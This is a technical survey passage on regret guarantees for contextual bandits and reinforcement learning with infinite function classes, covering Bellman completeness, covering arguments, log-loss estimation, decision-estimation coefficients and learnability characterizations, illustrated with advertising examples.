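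This algorithm has to find the action with the highest predicted reward, which can be slow on a continuum. It also takes that action with increasing probability, which is a problem for a site that later wants to evaluate another policy on the same data. The site needs the density with which it took each action, and a single action taken with positive probability has no density on a continuum. The 2023 paper removes both problems by treating all actions above a certain predicted reward alike. It needs on the order of τ ln τ draws from μ per round. The constant in its theorem is large. For a class with 20 parameters, where Reg is about 580, the bound is about 750,000 when τ = 10 and there are a million rounds.

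The table shows how much each structure reduces the regret bound. Its entries are √(D · T · estimation error), omitting constants, for T = 1,000,000 rounds and an estimation error of 290, which corresponds to a reward class with 20 smooth parameters.

| Actions | Factor D | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 unrelated | 10 | 54,000 |
| 1,000 unrelated | 1,000 | 540,000 |
| 1,000,000 unrelated | 1,000,000 | 17 million |
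| Any number, linear in a 50-dimensional embedding | 50 | 120,000 |
| Any number, logistic in that embedding, r = 25 | 31,250 | 3 million |
| Any number, benchmark with τ = 10 | 10 | 54,000 |
| Any number, benchmark with τ = 100 | 100 | 170,000 |

The bounds in rows three and five exceed the number of rounds, so they guarantee nothing. The last two rows use a weaker benchmark than the others, and how much weaker depends on the rewards. If the rewards at any two positions on [0,1] differ by at most the distance between them, the best tenth of the positions earns on average at most 0.05 less than the best position. For the best 1/τ of the positions, this loss is at most T/(2τ) over T rounds. Adding it to the regret and choosing the best τ gives ordinary regret of order T^(2/3) for a fixed estimation error. If each action sets m such positions at once, the exponent becomes (m + 1)/(m + 2).

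In the banner example, the best position earns 1, but the best tenth of the positions earns only 0.01 on average, so a learner can match the weaker benchmark by earning 0.01. For the benchmark to earn one half, τ must be 500, and the learner may have to search 500 positions.

Dong and colleagues weaken the benchmark differently, measuring regret against the worst approximate local maximum of the reward function. An approximate local maximum is a point where small changes to the action bring almost no improvement. Their algorithm, ViOlin, repeatedly takes the action that looks best under the current model and trains the model to predict the reward's value, slope and curvature. For a two-layer network, ViOlin's regret against this benchmark is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithms, and does not depend on the number of action dimensions.

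The guarantee requires rewards that are smooth in the action and free of noise. Dong and colleagues prove that with noise, in a special case, any algorithm needs at least about √m steps to find a local maximum, where m is the number of action dimensions. When the reward is linear and its parameter vector is one of N candidates, the guarantee also bounds ordinary regret over T rounds, at order T^(15/16) · (ln N)^(1/16). For a million candidates and a million rounds, that is about 500,000, half the largest possible reward.

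## Carrying the guarantee over to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike in a contextual bandit, the advertisement a site shows on one page can affect what the visitor does next. An irritating advertisement on page 2 of a visit may earn a click and still lose money, because it makes the visitor leave before page 3.

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). The learner plays T episodes, such as visits to the site, and each episode has H steps, such as pages viewed. H is called the horizon and no longer stands for metric entropy here. At each step the learner observes a state s, takes one of K actions and receives a reward. The next state s′ comes from a distribution that depends only on s and the action a. Regret is the gap between the best policy's expected total reward per episode and the learner's, summed over the T episodes. With H = 1 and the context as the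 state, this is a contextual bandit.

The optimal value Q\*ₕ(s,a) is the average total reward from step h to the end of the episode if the learner takes a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q\*ₕ(s,a) = average reward of a in s + average over s′ of max over a′ of Q\*ₕ₊₁(s′,a′),

where the value after the last step is zero. For any function f, the right-hand side with f in place of Q\*ₕ₊₁ is the Bellman backup of f, written Bf. The function class F now holds candidates for Q\*, each a sequence f₁, ..., f_H with one function per step, and realizability means that Q\* belongs to F.

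### A regression target that depends on the data

The learner never observes Q\*, so it works backwards. It fits f_H to the rewards of the last step. For each earlier step h it fits fₕ to the target

reward + max over a′ of fₕ₊₁(s′,a′).

This target contains the learner's estimate fₕ₊₁. Freedman's inequality requires a function fixed in advance, but the learner fitted fₕ₊₁ to data from the same episodes.

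Suppose an action leads to one of a million equally likely next states, and the learner has taken it 1,000 times. Consider the function that equals 1 on the states reached in those 1,000 tries and 0 everywhere else. Its average over the data is 1, but its average over all million states is at most 0.001. A learner whose value estimates could take this form would learn nothing from its data.

For a finite class, a union bound solves the problem. With N possible estimates at step h + 1 and N candidates at step h, a bound over all N² pairs replaces ln N with 2 ln N. For an infinite class, the proof has to cover every value estimate the algorithm could produce. That set can be much larger than F, because many algorithms add an exploration bonus to their estimates.

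### Linear MDPs and the cost of covering the bonus

*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2019) carries the regret guarantee over to linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has a known d-dimensional feature vector φ(s,a), and both the average reward and the probability of each next state are linear in φ. The Bellman backup of any function is then linear in φ, so linear regression is correctly specified at every step.

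Their algorithm, LSVI-UCB, recomputes its estimates before each episode. For each step, from the last to the first, it does the following:

1. It fits a weight vector w to the targets by regularized least squares.
2. It adds the bonus β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over past data plus the identity matrix. The quantity 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) acts as the number of observations in the direction φ, so the bonus is large for unfamiliar actions.
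3. It caps the result at H.

The learner then takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. If β is large enough, the estimates are, with high probability, at least as high as Q\* everywhere.

Each value estimate depends on w, which has d entries, and on the matrix Λ, which has d². The sup-norm entropy of all possible estimates at scale ε is therefore at most

d ln(1 + 4W/ε) + d² ln(1 + 8√d·β²/ε²),

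where W is the largest possible length of w. For d = 20 and a million episodes, with β = dH and ε = dH/T, the first term is about 430 and the second about 12,500. For one fixed value function, the corresponding part of the error bound would be about 140. Covering all the estimates makes the bonus in this example more than nine times as wide. In general β grows from order H√d to order Hd, and the regret becomes

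√(d³H⁴T),

up to logarithmic factors. The bound does not depend on the number of states or actions.

If the true transitions and rewards are only within ζ of linear ones (in total variation distance for the transitions), the same regret bound holds with an added term of order ζdH²T. With d = 20, H = 10 and ζ = 0.001, the added term is about 2 per episode, where the largest possible reward is 10.

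Later algorithms removed the factor √d that comes from the cover. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) splits each value estimate into the optimal value function and a remainder. The optimal value function is unknown but fixed, so it needs no cover. The remainder needs one, but it shrinks as the learner improves, so it adds little to the regret bound even when multiplied by the factor from the cover.

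This argument requires estimates that never increase from one episode to the next. The algorithm, LSVI-UCB++, therefore takes the minimum of each new estimate and all the earlier ones. The covering entropy of the class of such minimums is proportional to the number of functions in each minimum. To keep that number small, the algorithm updates its estimates only when the determinant of Λ at some step has doubled, which happens on the order of dH ln T times.

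| Result | Regret, up to logarithms | d = 20, H = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | √(d³H⁴T) | 8,900·√T |
| LSVI-UCB++ | d√(H³T) + d⁷H⁸ | 630·√T + 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | d√(H³T) | 630·√T |

LSVI-UCB++ has the optimal rate, but its bound includes a very large term that does not grow with T. In the example, the older bound falls below the trivial bound of 10 per episode after about 800,000 episodes and stays smaller than the LSVI-UCB++ bound until about 10²⁶ episodes.

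*VOQL*, which uses a different construction, and *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* also reached this leading term in 2022. The second paper originally contained an error in the step that keeps the estimates monotone, and a later version fixed it by updating rarely. *A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extended the rare updates to general classes with a bounded eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner can be uncertain about the action it takes.

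### Bellman completeness

In a linear MDP, the backup of every function belongs to the class. For a general class, theorists usually assume a weaker property called Bellman completeness, which requires the backup of every function in Fₕ₊₁ to belong to Fₕ.

The fast rate requires comparing the squared loss of fₕ with that of Bfₕ₊₁, the function that gives the true mean of the targets. Bfₕ₊₁ takes the place of f\* in the factorization that links the variance of the excess loss to its mean, and it changes with fₕ₊₁. A single realizability assumption is therefore not enough, because the class must contain Bfₕ₊₁ for every possible fₕ₊₁.

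Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the last step earns a reward of 1 if the state is at least θ, so the value function at that step is a threshold. If the step before it moves the state by a uniformly random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the backup of the threshold is a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.2. One step earlier, the same noise turns the ramp into an S-shaped curve. A class that contains only thresholds is therefore not complete, and the right class depends on the noise, which the learner does not know. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that completeness can rarely be checked in advance.

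Adding functions to a realizable class in bandits keeps it realizable, and the only drawback is larger entropy. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that in reinforcement learning, adding a single function can destroy completeness, because the function's backup may lie outside the class. One could add that backup, then the backup of the backup, and so on to the first step. This takes at most H − 1 additions for a known MDP, but the learner cannot compute backups without knowing the transitions.

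Replacing a complete class F with a finite net can also break completeness, because the backup of a center is usually not itself a center. If the net covers F to within ε in sup-norm, it is still complete up to ε, because the backup of a center belongs to F and so lies within ε of some center. These errors can add up over the steps, but a scale of 1/(HT) makes them negligible and adds only a logarithmic term for parametric classes. An empirical cover doesn't guarantee approximate completeness, because the backup uses the values of f at all the next states that a new policy might reach, including states absent from the data.

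The theorem applied to the net must allow this small error. For the algorithm in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, an approximation error of ε in realizability and completeness lowers the value of the final policy by at most order C·H²·ε·ln T, where C is the coverability coefficient (explained below). The paper also relaxes completeness by letting the backups lie in a larger helper class G, so F need not be closed under backups, and the entropy of G enters the bound as well.

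### Bonuses for general classes

For a general class, a natural bonus for a state and action is the most that two functions in the class can differ there while agreeing closely on the past data. This bonus depends on the whole dataset, which has ten million data points after a million episodes of ten steps. A cover of all such bonus functions could therefore have an entropy that grows in proportion to T, which would make the regret bound useless.

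*Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2020), by Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang, avoids this by computing the bonus from a small sample of the data. A data point's sensitivity is the largest share it can contribute to the total squared distance between two functions in the class. The algorithm keeps each point with probability proportional to its sensitivity and gives the kept points more weight to compensate. The sensitivities sum to at most the eluder dimension of the class, up to logarithmic factors. For linear functions of d features, the sum is at most d, so with 20 features the average sensitivity of ten million points is at most 0.000002. A small weighted sample therefore gives nearly the same distances as the full dataset, and few distinct bonus functions are possible.

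This approach requires a strong form of completeness. An estimate plus its bonus is generally outside F, so Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang assume that the backup of every bounded function belongs to F. Linear MDPs satisfy this assumption, but linear Bellman completeness does not guarantee it, because it requires only that backups of linear functions are linear. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) explains that backups of the usual quadratic bonuses are not generally linear, which is one reason why the setting seems to need little data but a great deal of computation.

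### GOLF and the Bellman eluder dimension

Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, avoid bonuses altogether. Their algorithm, GOLF, works as follows in each episode:

1. It keeps every candidate f in F that passes a test at each step h. The squared loss of fₕ on the targets built from fₕ₊₁ must exceed the smallest loss of any function in Fₕ on the same targets by at most a margin β.
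2. Among the survivors, it picks the f that predicts the highest total reward from the start of the episode.
3. It follows the policy that f recommends for the whole episode and adds the observations to the data.

The value estimates always belong to F, so the proof only has to cover F. The margin β is of order ln N for a finite class and of order the sup-norm entropy at scale 1/T for an infinite one, plus logarithms of T and H. For linear functions, β has no d² term.

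Comparing fₕ with the best function on the same targets is necessary because the next state is random. Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct prediction of 1/2 has a squared loss of 1/4, while a candidate that wrongly values both next states at 1/2 has zero loss. Raw losses therefore favor candidates whose next-step values barely vary. Subtracting the smallest achievable loss removes the effect of the randomness if the class contains the backup, which is why this step needs completeness.

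The total reward that f predicts, minus what its policy actually earns, equals the sum over the steps of the average Bellman error fₕ − Bfₕ₊₁ along the policy's path. Because GOLF is optimistic and Q\* passes the test, the prediction is at least the optimal value, so the regret in the episode is at most this sum. If the regret is large, some Bellman error must therefore be large on average under the new policy, although it was small under the earlier ones.

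The Bellman eluder dimension counts how often this can happen. It adapts the eluder dimension in two ways. It measures Bellman errors instead of differences between functions, and it replaces single points by probability distributions over states and actions, such as those that policies produce. A distribution is ε-independent of earlier ones if some candidate's average Bellman errors have squares that sum to at most ε² over the earlier distributions, but its average error exceeds ε in absolute value on the new one. If D is this dimension and rewards add up to at most 1 per episode, the regret is of order

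H√(T × D × entropy of F),

up to logarithmic factors. D is small for linear MDPs, for generalized linear functions and for every class with a small eluder dimension.

Averaging over distributions helps on the two-action problem where optimism in each context separately fails. GOLF picks one regressor before it sees the context. With a million equally likely contexts, a wrong regressor's policy loses 1/2 in only one of them. GOLF's total expected loss over a million visitors is therefore at most 1/2, compared with about 316,000 for the learner that is optimistic in each context separately.

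Completeness is not always necessary when the learner can explore. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi also analyze an older algorithm, OLIVE, which eliminates candidates using the average of their unsquared Bellman errors. The randomness of the next state does not bias this average, so OLIVE needs only realizability. It requires more episodes than GOLF and has no regret guarantee of order √T.

### Coverability and rewards seen only at the end

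Coverability, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures the cost of exploration by a property of the MDP alone. Let μ be a distribution over states and actions at each step. The coverability coefficient C is the smallest number for which some choice of μ satisfies

(probability that a policy reaches s and takes a) ≤ C × μ(s,a)

for every policy, step, state and action. The learner does not need to know μ. For a contextual bandit with i.i.d. contexts, one can choose μ by drawing a context and then an action uniformly, which gives C = K however many contexts there are. With S states, C is at most S × K. It can also be small with infinitely many states. If the density of every transition is at most ρ times that of some base distribution, then C is at most ρK after the first step.

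*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* uses this coefficient for a learner that sees only the total reward of an episode, as when a site learns whether a visitor bought something but not which page persuaded them. The result covers infinite classes through sup-norm covers. If d measures the entropy of the value, reward and helper classes, up to logarithms, the learner finds a policy within ε of the best after about

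C × d × H³/ε²

episodes. For C = 50, d = 20, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 100 million episodes, omitting constants and logarithms. The algorithm has to choose the value function and the reward model jointly. The paper shows that fitting the reward model first and exploring afterwards can leave the learner stuck, with no finite number of episodes sufficient.

If transitions are deterministic, the method does not need completeness. The reward at each step then equals Q\*ₕ(sₕ,aₕ) minus the optimal value of the next state, so the learner can add up these differences for each candidate and compare the sum directly with the observed total reward.

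Learning can take far more episodes when per-step rewards are missing. The paper constructs problems with two steps, known transitions and a generalized linear reward with d parameters, in which any learner that sees only total rewards needs a number of episodes exponential in d. With a reward at each step, about d²/ε² episodes suffice, even though the metric entropy is the same in both cases.

### Learning the transitions with log loss

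A learner can also estimate the transition probabilities themselves, which removes the need for a cover of the value estimates and for the completeness assumption. If the estimated distribution of the next state is within Hellinger distance D of the true one, then the averages of any function with values between 0 and H under the two distributions differ by at most H × D, even if the function depends on the data. (The squared Hellinger distance is the sum over outcomes of the squared differences between the square roots of the two probabilities.) However, the learner then needs a class of transition models with small entropy. The transition models of linear MDPs do not form such a class, because their unknown measures can have infinitely many degrees of freedom.

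Learners usually fit transition models by maximum likelihood, which minimizes the log loss −ln p(s′), where p(s′) is the probability the model gave to the state that occurred. For squared loss, changing a function by at most ε in sup-norm changes the loss by at most 2ε. Log loss has no such bound, because a model that gives a next state probability 0 and one that gives it 0.001 are very close in sup-norm, but if that state occurs, their losses are infinite and 6.9. A proof that replaces a model by the nearest center of a sup-norm cover therefore fails for log loss.

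One remedy is to keep all probabilities above some δ. Bilodeau, Foster and Roy (2020), in *Tight Bounds on Minimax Regret under Logarithmic Loss via Self-Concordance*, explain that this gives poor rates for rich classes because the loss can still change as fast as 1/δ and the restriction can add regret of order δT over T rounds.

A better remedy is to adjust the centers. Liu, Attias and Roy (2024), in *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts*, do this for two outcomes by replacing each center's probability v by (v + α)/(1 + 2α), where α is the scale of the cover. If f is within α of v, then f is at most 1 + 2α times the adjusted probability. The adjusted center therefore loses at most ln(1 + 2α) more than f in any round, and the regret is at most

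T ln(1 + 2α) + entropy at scale α.

With α = 1/T the first term is at most 2, so classes with d smooth parameters again cost about d ln T.

With m possible next states, the same adjustment adds up to T ln(1 + mα) to the log loss, so the scale α has to be about 1/(mT). For parametric classes, this adds only about d ln m to the log covering number. With a continuum of next states, m is infinite, so the method fails and the proof needs brackets. The upper half of a bracket is a function that is at least as large as the model's density everywhere but has total mass at most 1 + α. Dividing it by its mass gives a distribution whose log loss exceeds the model's by at most ln(1 + α). Adding α to every probability also gives such an upper function, but only works when there are few outcomes.

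For richer classes, regret grows faster under log loss than under squared loss. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that if the sequential entropy grows as (1/ε)^p, the best regret guarantee in terms of this entropy is of order T^(p/(p+1)) over T rounds, and that regret for Lipschitz classes is of this order. For p = 1 and a million rounds, this rate gives 1,000, compared with 100 for squared loss.

*On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy* measures distances between the square roots of probabilities, as the Hellinger distance does. The probabilities 0 and 0.0001 are then 0.01 apart, while 0.5 and 0.5001 are only 0.00007 apart, so the cover is finer near zero, where log loss is more sensitive. If this entropy has exponent p of at most 2, the regret is of order T^(p/(p+2)), the same rate as for squared loss, and the paper proves a matching lower bound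 for two outcomes. A class whose probabilities all lie between 0.1 and 0.9 has the same exponent with or without the square roots, so it gets this faster rate. If probabilities can approach zero, taking square roots can double the exponent from p to 2p, which for p up to 1 gives T^(p/(p+1)) again.

No bound based only on the size of a sequential cover is tight for every class. Liu and colleagues show this with linear functions on a unit ball of unlimited dimension and the absolute values of those functions. The two classes have sequential entropies of the same order, but the best possible regret is of order √T for the first and T^(2/3) for the second. The contextual Shtarkov sum is the total, over all possible sequences of outcomes, of the highest probability that any model in the class assigns to each sequence. Its logarithm, for the worst tree of contexts, equals the best possible regret.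 For N models the sum is at most N, because each model's probabilities add up to 1, so the best possible regret is at most ln N. For most infinite classes the sum is hard to compute.

### Contextual MDPs

In a contextual MDP, the learner sees a context at the start of each episode, such as a visitor's profile, and both rewards and transitions depend on it. Levy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs*, assume i.i.d. contexts, S states, and finite realizable classes F for the losses and P for the transitions. They fit F by least squares and P by log loss, and prove regret of order

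H⁴√(T·S·K·ln(|F||P|)),

up to logarithmic factors, where |F| and |P| are the numbers of functions. The dependence on S and K is the best possible. The previous best bound without further assumptions contained S⁴K³ in place of SK, which for 100 states and ten actions makes it 10,000 times larger, apart from the powers of H. Even so, with H = 10 and a million pairs of models, the new bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 14 billion episodes.

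The number of states appears in the bound, so function approximation helps the learner generalize across contexts but not across states. According to the paper, its results extend beyond finite context spaces with an "appropriate dimension or discretization", for which it cites a textbook. For infinite function classes, a sup-norm cover works for the losses, as it does for Levy and Mansour's bandit algorithm. For the transitions, the cover's centers must be fixed in advance because the learner's policy changes in every episode, and they also need the adjustment for log loss. With d smooth parameters, ln|P| then becomes about d ln(ST). Thresholds and other classes without a small sup-norm cover need a separate argument.

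### Data collected in advance

In offline reinforcement learning the learner receives a fixed dataset and cannot explore, so the data must cover the states and actions that matter. The usual condition, concentrability, bounds the ratio between the probability that a policy reaches a state-action pair and that pair's frequency in the data. Coverability is weaker because it requires only that some distribution satisfy such a bound, not that the dataset come from it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the bound can be exponentially large in the horizon if it must hold for every policy. Pessimistic methods, which penalize actions that are rare in the data, need the data to cover only the policy the learner is compared with.

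The moving target is easier to handle when the data are fixed. If the episodes are independent, the learner can split them into H parts and use a different part for each step. The estimate fₕ₊₁ is then independent of the data used to fit fₕ, so the proof doesn't need a cover of the value estimates. However, each regression uses only 1/H of the data.

Splitting does not remove the need for completeness, because Bfₕ₊₁ may still lie outside the class. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) summarizes what is known about learning without completeness. In 2022 Foster and others proved that realizability and concentrability together are not enough for learning from a reasonable amount of offline data. Xie and Jiang obtained a partial positive result in 2021 with an algorithm that compares candidate value functions in pairs and whose only assumption about the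 class is realizability.

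## Recognising when no extension exists

When an attempt to extend a finite-class guarantee to an infinite class fails, a better proof may still exist, or the class may allow no guarantee at all. Thresholds allow none against an opponent who picks midpoints, because every learner loses T/4. Several papers prove similar negative results for other classes and guarantees, and some provide tests that are easier than searching for a proof.

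### Bounds that contain N itself

Some guarantees for finite classes grow with the class size N rather than ln N. A cover cannot extend these to infinite classes, because only the logarithm of a covering number is small. For 20 smooth parameters and a million rounds, the cover has about e²⁹⁰ elements, so ln N is about 290.

Regret bounds that use a gap are the main example of guarantees that do not always extend. Suppose the best advertisement beats the others by at least Δ in every context. With K unrelated advertisements and no contexts, regret can be as low as K ln T/Δ, far below √(KT). Foster and Rakhlin proved in 2020 that no algorithm achieves the analogous bound, about K ln N/Δ, for every class of N regressors.

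The construction has two advertisements and N contexts. Advertisement A always earns 0.75. Advertisement B earns 0.5, except that in at most one context it earns 1. The class has one regressor for each possible special context and one for the case where there is none. Rewards have no noise, and the gap is 0.25 in every context. Visitors arrive in N blocks of T/N, and all visitors in a block share a context. To find out whether a block's context is special, the site has to show B at least once, which adds 0.25 to the regret if it isn't.

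The proof takes N = √(2T) and first supposes that no context is special.

1. If the learner's expected regret is above (1/4) · T/N, the bound already holds.
2. Otherwise it shows B at most T/N times on average over the whole run. There are N blocks, so in some block it shows B at most T/N² = 1/2 times on average. With probability at least one half, it never shows B in that block.
3. Now make that block's context the special one. The learner sees no difference until it shows B there, so with probability at least one half it still misses the whole block and loses 1/4 on each of T/N visitors.

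In both cases some regressor in the class forces regret of at least √T/16. For a million visitors this is 63 clicks, close to the hoped-for bound K ln N/Δ, which is 58. For a trillion visitors it is 62,500 clicks, while the hoped-for bound is 113.

The infinite version of this class has one regressor for every positive integer, plus the one without a special context. Its pseudo-dimension is 1. The ordinary guarantee extends to it because the aggregating algorithm can start from a prior over an infinite list, and SquareCB's regret then grows as √T for any given special context. The gap-dependent guarantee does not extend, because for every T the infinite class contains the finite class that forces regret of √T/16. Since one guarantee can extend to a class when another does not, it helps to check how N enters each finite bound before looking for a cover.

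Logarithmic regret is still possible under stronger assumptions. Optimistic algorithms and Thompson sampling achieve it for linear functions and other classes of bounded eluder dimension, but the class above has eluder dimension at least N. Foster and Rakhlin also cite an older algorithm, Epoch-Greedy, whose regret is logarithmic in T when the best policy beats every other policy by a fixed amount on average over contexts. In their construction, the second-best policy errs in only one of N contexts, so this average gap is of order 1/√T, which is too small for Epoch-Greedy's guarantee to give logarithmic regret.

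### One rewarding point on a line

The class can also be impossible to learn. Let the actions be the real numbers between 0 and 1, where one action, θ, earns 1 and all others earn 0. The pseudo-dimension is again 1. But if θ is drawn uniformly at random, a learner has probability zero of finding it in any finite number of attempts, because each 0 it observes rules out only one point. Its regret after T rounds is therefore T. Storing the actions as 32-bit numbers makes the class finite, with ln N about 22, but the learner then needs about two billion attempts on average.

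The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), the value of a one-round game that trades regret against information, does not always show that no extension exists. In the version where the learner's prediction ĝ must belong to the class, ĝ puts the reward at some point b, and the learner takes b. If ĝ is right, the regret is 0. If ĝ is wrong, the regret is 1, but the squared error is also 1, so the DEC subtracts γ. The DEC is therefore zero for γ of at least 1. It is also zero when there are only two points, a problem the learner can solve with one try. The difficulty is entirely in the estimation error, because on the line the prediction is wrong at b in every round.

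The DEC changes if ĝ can be an average of functions in the class. An average of m of them predicts 1/m at m points and 0 elsewhere. Whatever distribution the learner uses, the opponent can put the reward at a point the learner has probability zero of choosing. The regret is then 1 and the squared error is at most 1/m², so for every γ, the DEC approaches 1 as m grows. If there are only two points, the DEC is still at most zero when γ is 2 or more. Whether a small DEC can be trusted therefore depends on which predictions the definition allows. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) credits Hanneke and Wang with the general finding that the DEC does not determine which noisy bandit problems are learnable.

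### A single distribution that suits every function

A more direct test asks whether the learner could succeed by guessing. Choose one probability distribution over actions, before seeing any data. For each reward function in the class, compute the probability that a random draw lands on an action within ε of that function's best. The worst of these probabilities, for the best choice of distribution, is the maximin volume. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, work with its inverse, the fractional covering number, written M(ε) here:

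M(ε) is the minimum, over distributions p on actions, of the maximum, over f in F, of 1 / (the probability under p of an action within ε of the best for f).

| Class | M(ε) |
|---|---|
| K unrelated actions | at most K |
| One rewarding point on a line | infinite |
| Banner positions, reward 1 − 1000·\|a − θ\| or 0 | 1,000 at ε = 1/2 |
| Discounts with an unknown buying threshold | 1 |
| Linear rewards on the unit ball, d = 20 | about 70 million at ε = 0.1 |

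Any distribution on a line gives positive probability to at most countably many points, so some θ always has probability zero. In the discount problem, the highest discount is best for every threshold, so M is 1. In the linear case, the good actions form a small cap around the direction of θ, and in 20 dimensions this cap covers about one part in 70 million of the sphere.

Chen and colleagues prove that with Gaussian noise of variance 1, a class of reward functions is learnable if and only if M(ε) is finite for every ε > 0. A class is learnable if, for each accuracy ε, some finite number of rounds is enough to bring average regret below ε, whichever function in the class is true.

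One direction is simple. If M is finite, about M draws from p will probably include a good action, and the learner can treat the drawn actions as unrelated arms. Chen and colleagues bound the regret by Tε plus a term of order √(T · M(ε)), up to logarithmic factors.

The other direction uses their extension of Fano's method, a standard way to prove lower bounds in statistics. It compares the learner's real run with an imaginary one in which the rewards come from a fixed reference model, unrelated to the true function. In the imaginary run the learner is only guessing, so against the hardest random choice of f its final action is good with probability at most 1/M. Each round of real data can move the two runs apart by only a limited amount, because rewards between 0 and 1 barely show through noise of variance 1. To have a better than even chance of a good final action, the learner therefore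 needs at least

ln M(2ε) − 2 rounds.

The lower bound contains ln M and the upper bound M/ε², so the gap between them is exponential. For M = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring small differences in scale, the bounds only place the number of rounds needed between 12 and 100 million. No sharper result in terms of M alone is possible, because K unrelated actions need a number of rounds proportional to M, while for linear rewards a number polynomial in ln M is enough. A finite M therefore implies that some guarantee exists but gives little information about how good it is.

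*A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (2026) covers the case where an opponent can pick a new reward function from the class in every round. The class is then learnable exactly when the maximin volume of its convex hull, the set of all averages of its members, is positive at every scale. This condition can be much harder to meet than the one for a fixed reward function. Suppose a site has two fixed advertisements, L and R, and a continuum of banner positions. In every reward function, one of L and R earns 1 and the other 0, one hidden position θ earns 3/4, and all other positions earn 0. If the function is fixed, a coin flip between L and R finds the best action half the time, so M is at most 2. But if an opponent keeps θ fixed and swaps L and R at random, both earn 1/2 on average. The hidden position is then best by 1/4, the learner cannot find it, and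 the regret is T/4. Averaging the two functions for each θ gives a class whose maximin volume is zero for any ε below 1/4. A proof that assumes a fixed f\* may therefore fail when the reward function changes between rounds, even for a class with M = 2.

### The gap between DEC lower and upper bounds

For a finite class of size N, the DEC gives lower and upper bounds on the number of rounds the learner needs, and the two differ by a factor of ln N. For an infinite class, replacing ln N with the metric entropy can make this factor large, but the factor is only sometimes necessary.

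A bandit with 20 unrelated actions and one with linear rewards on the unit ball in 20 dimensions both have a DEC of order 20/γ and a metric entropy of order 20 ln(1/ε). The table shows the number of rounds needed to reach average regret ε = 0.1 in each, ignoring constants and logarithms of 1/ε.

| | 20 unrelated actions | Linear, 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| DEC lower bound | K/ε² = 2,000 | d/ε² = 2,000 |
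| True requirement | K/ε² = 2,000 | d²/ε² = 40,000 |
| DEC times metric entropy | K²/ε² = 40,000 | d²/ε² = 40,000 |
| DEC times ln M | K ln K/ε² = 6,000 | d²/ε² = 40,000 |

The first and third rows are identical for the two problems, but the true requirements differ by a factor of 20, so no formula that uses only the DEC and the metric entropy could be right for both.

Chen and colleagues attribute the loose lower bound to its proof method. The DEC argument compares the truth with one alternative at a time, as in Le Cam's two-point method, so it measures how hard it is to notice that a prediction is wrong. In the linear problem the learner also has to find out which of exponentially many directions is right, which adds a further factor of d. Their bound accounts for this by adding ln M to the argument. With 20 unrelated actions, ln M is only ln 20, or about 3, because there are 20 candidates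 for the best action however many reward functions there are.

For a convex class, one that contains all averages of its members, the number of rounds needed is at least the larger of the DEC requirement and ln M, and at most about their product. The upper bound is therefore at most about the square of the lower bound. The theorem also needs some regularity of the DEC and, in its simplest form, a finite set of actions. Unrelated actions, linear rewards, smooth rewards and concave rewards all form convex classes. Using ln M in place of the metric entropy gives a large improvement for concave rewards in d dimensions, where the metric entropy is exponential in d but ln M is only of order d, up to logarithms.

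For other classes the upper bound contains the DEC of the convex hull, which can be much larger. Chen and colleagues show that the DEC of the class itself cannot replace it in general, because there is a class of reinforcement learning problems with hidden states where the amount of exploration needed is not polynomial in that DEC and the logarithm of the number of policies. Someone with a nonconvex class should therefore compute the DEC of its convex hull before concluding that little exploration is needed.

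### Why there is no VC dimension for bandits

In classification from independent data, the VC dimension completely determines whether a class is learnable. Brukhim and colleagues proved that no similar number exists for bandits if it must have a property shared by all the standard dimensions, including the eluder dimension: whenever the number is at least d, one can demonstrate this with finitely many points and the values that functions in the class take there. For example, three points and eight functions are enough to show that a class has VC dimension at least 3.

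The proof is short and works for rewards without noise.

1. Take any such dimension and a class F for which it is at least d. A finite set X of points demonstrates this.
2. Pick an action x₀ outside X. Change every function in F at x₀ only, so that its value there encodes the location of its best action.
3. The functions have not changed on X, so the same demonstration works and the dimension of the new class is still at least d.
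4. The learner can now take x₀, read off the location and try it. If the reward there is lower than the one at x₀, then x₀ itself is best. Two queries are always enough.

Since d was arbitrary, the dimension can be as large as one likes on classes that take two queries to learn.

Suppose one of 1,000 banner positions earns 1 and the others earn nothing. The eluder dimension is about 1,000, and finding the good position takes about 1,000 attempts in the worst case. Suppose the site also has a button that earns 0.437 if position 437 is the good one, 0.438 if it is position 438, and so on. The eluder dimension is still about 1,000, but trying the button once reveals the good position.

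The trick depends on reading the reward exactly. With noise of variance 1, n clicks on the button give its value to within about 1/√n, which leaves about 1,000/√n positions to try. The total, n + 1,000/√n, is smallest when n is about 63, which gives about 190 rounds, ignoring constants. In general this strategy takes about K^(2/3) rounds for K positions, and Brukhim and colleagues show that no strategy does better for a class of this type, up to logarithmic factors. When the noise is small enough, one query suffices again. With an infinite list of positions, they find a class that takes one query to learn without noise but cannot be learned at all if there is any Gaussian noise, however little.

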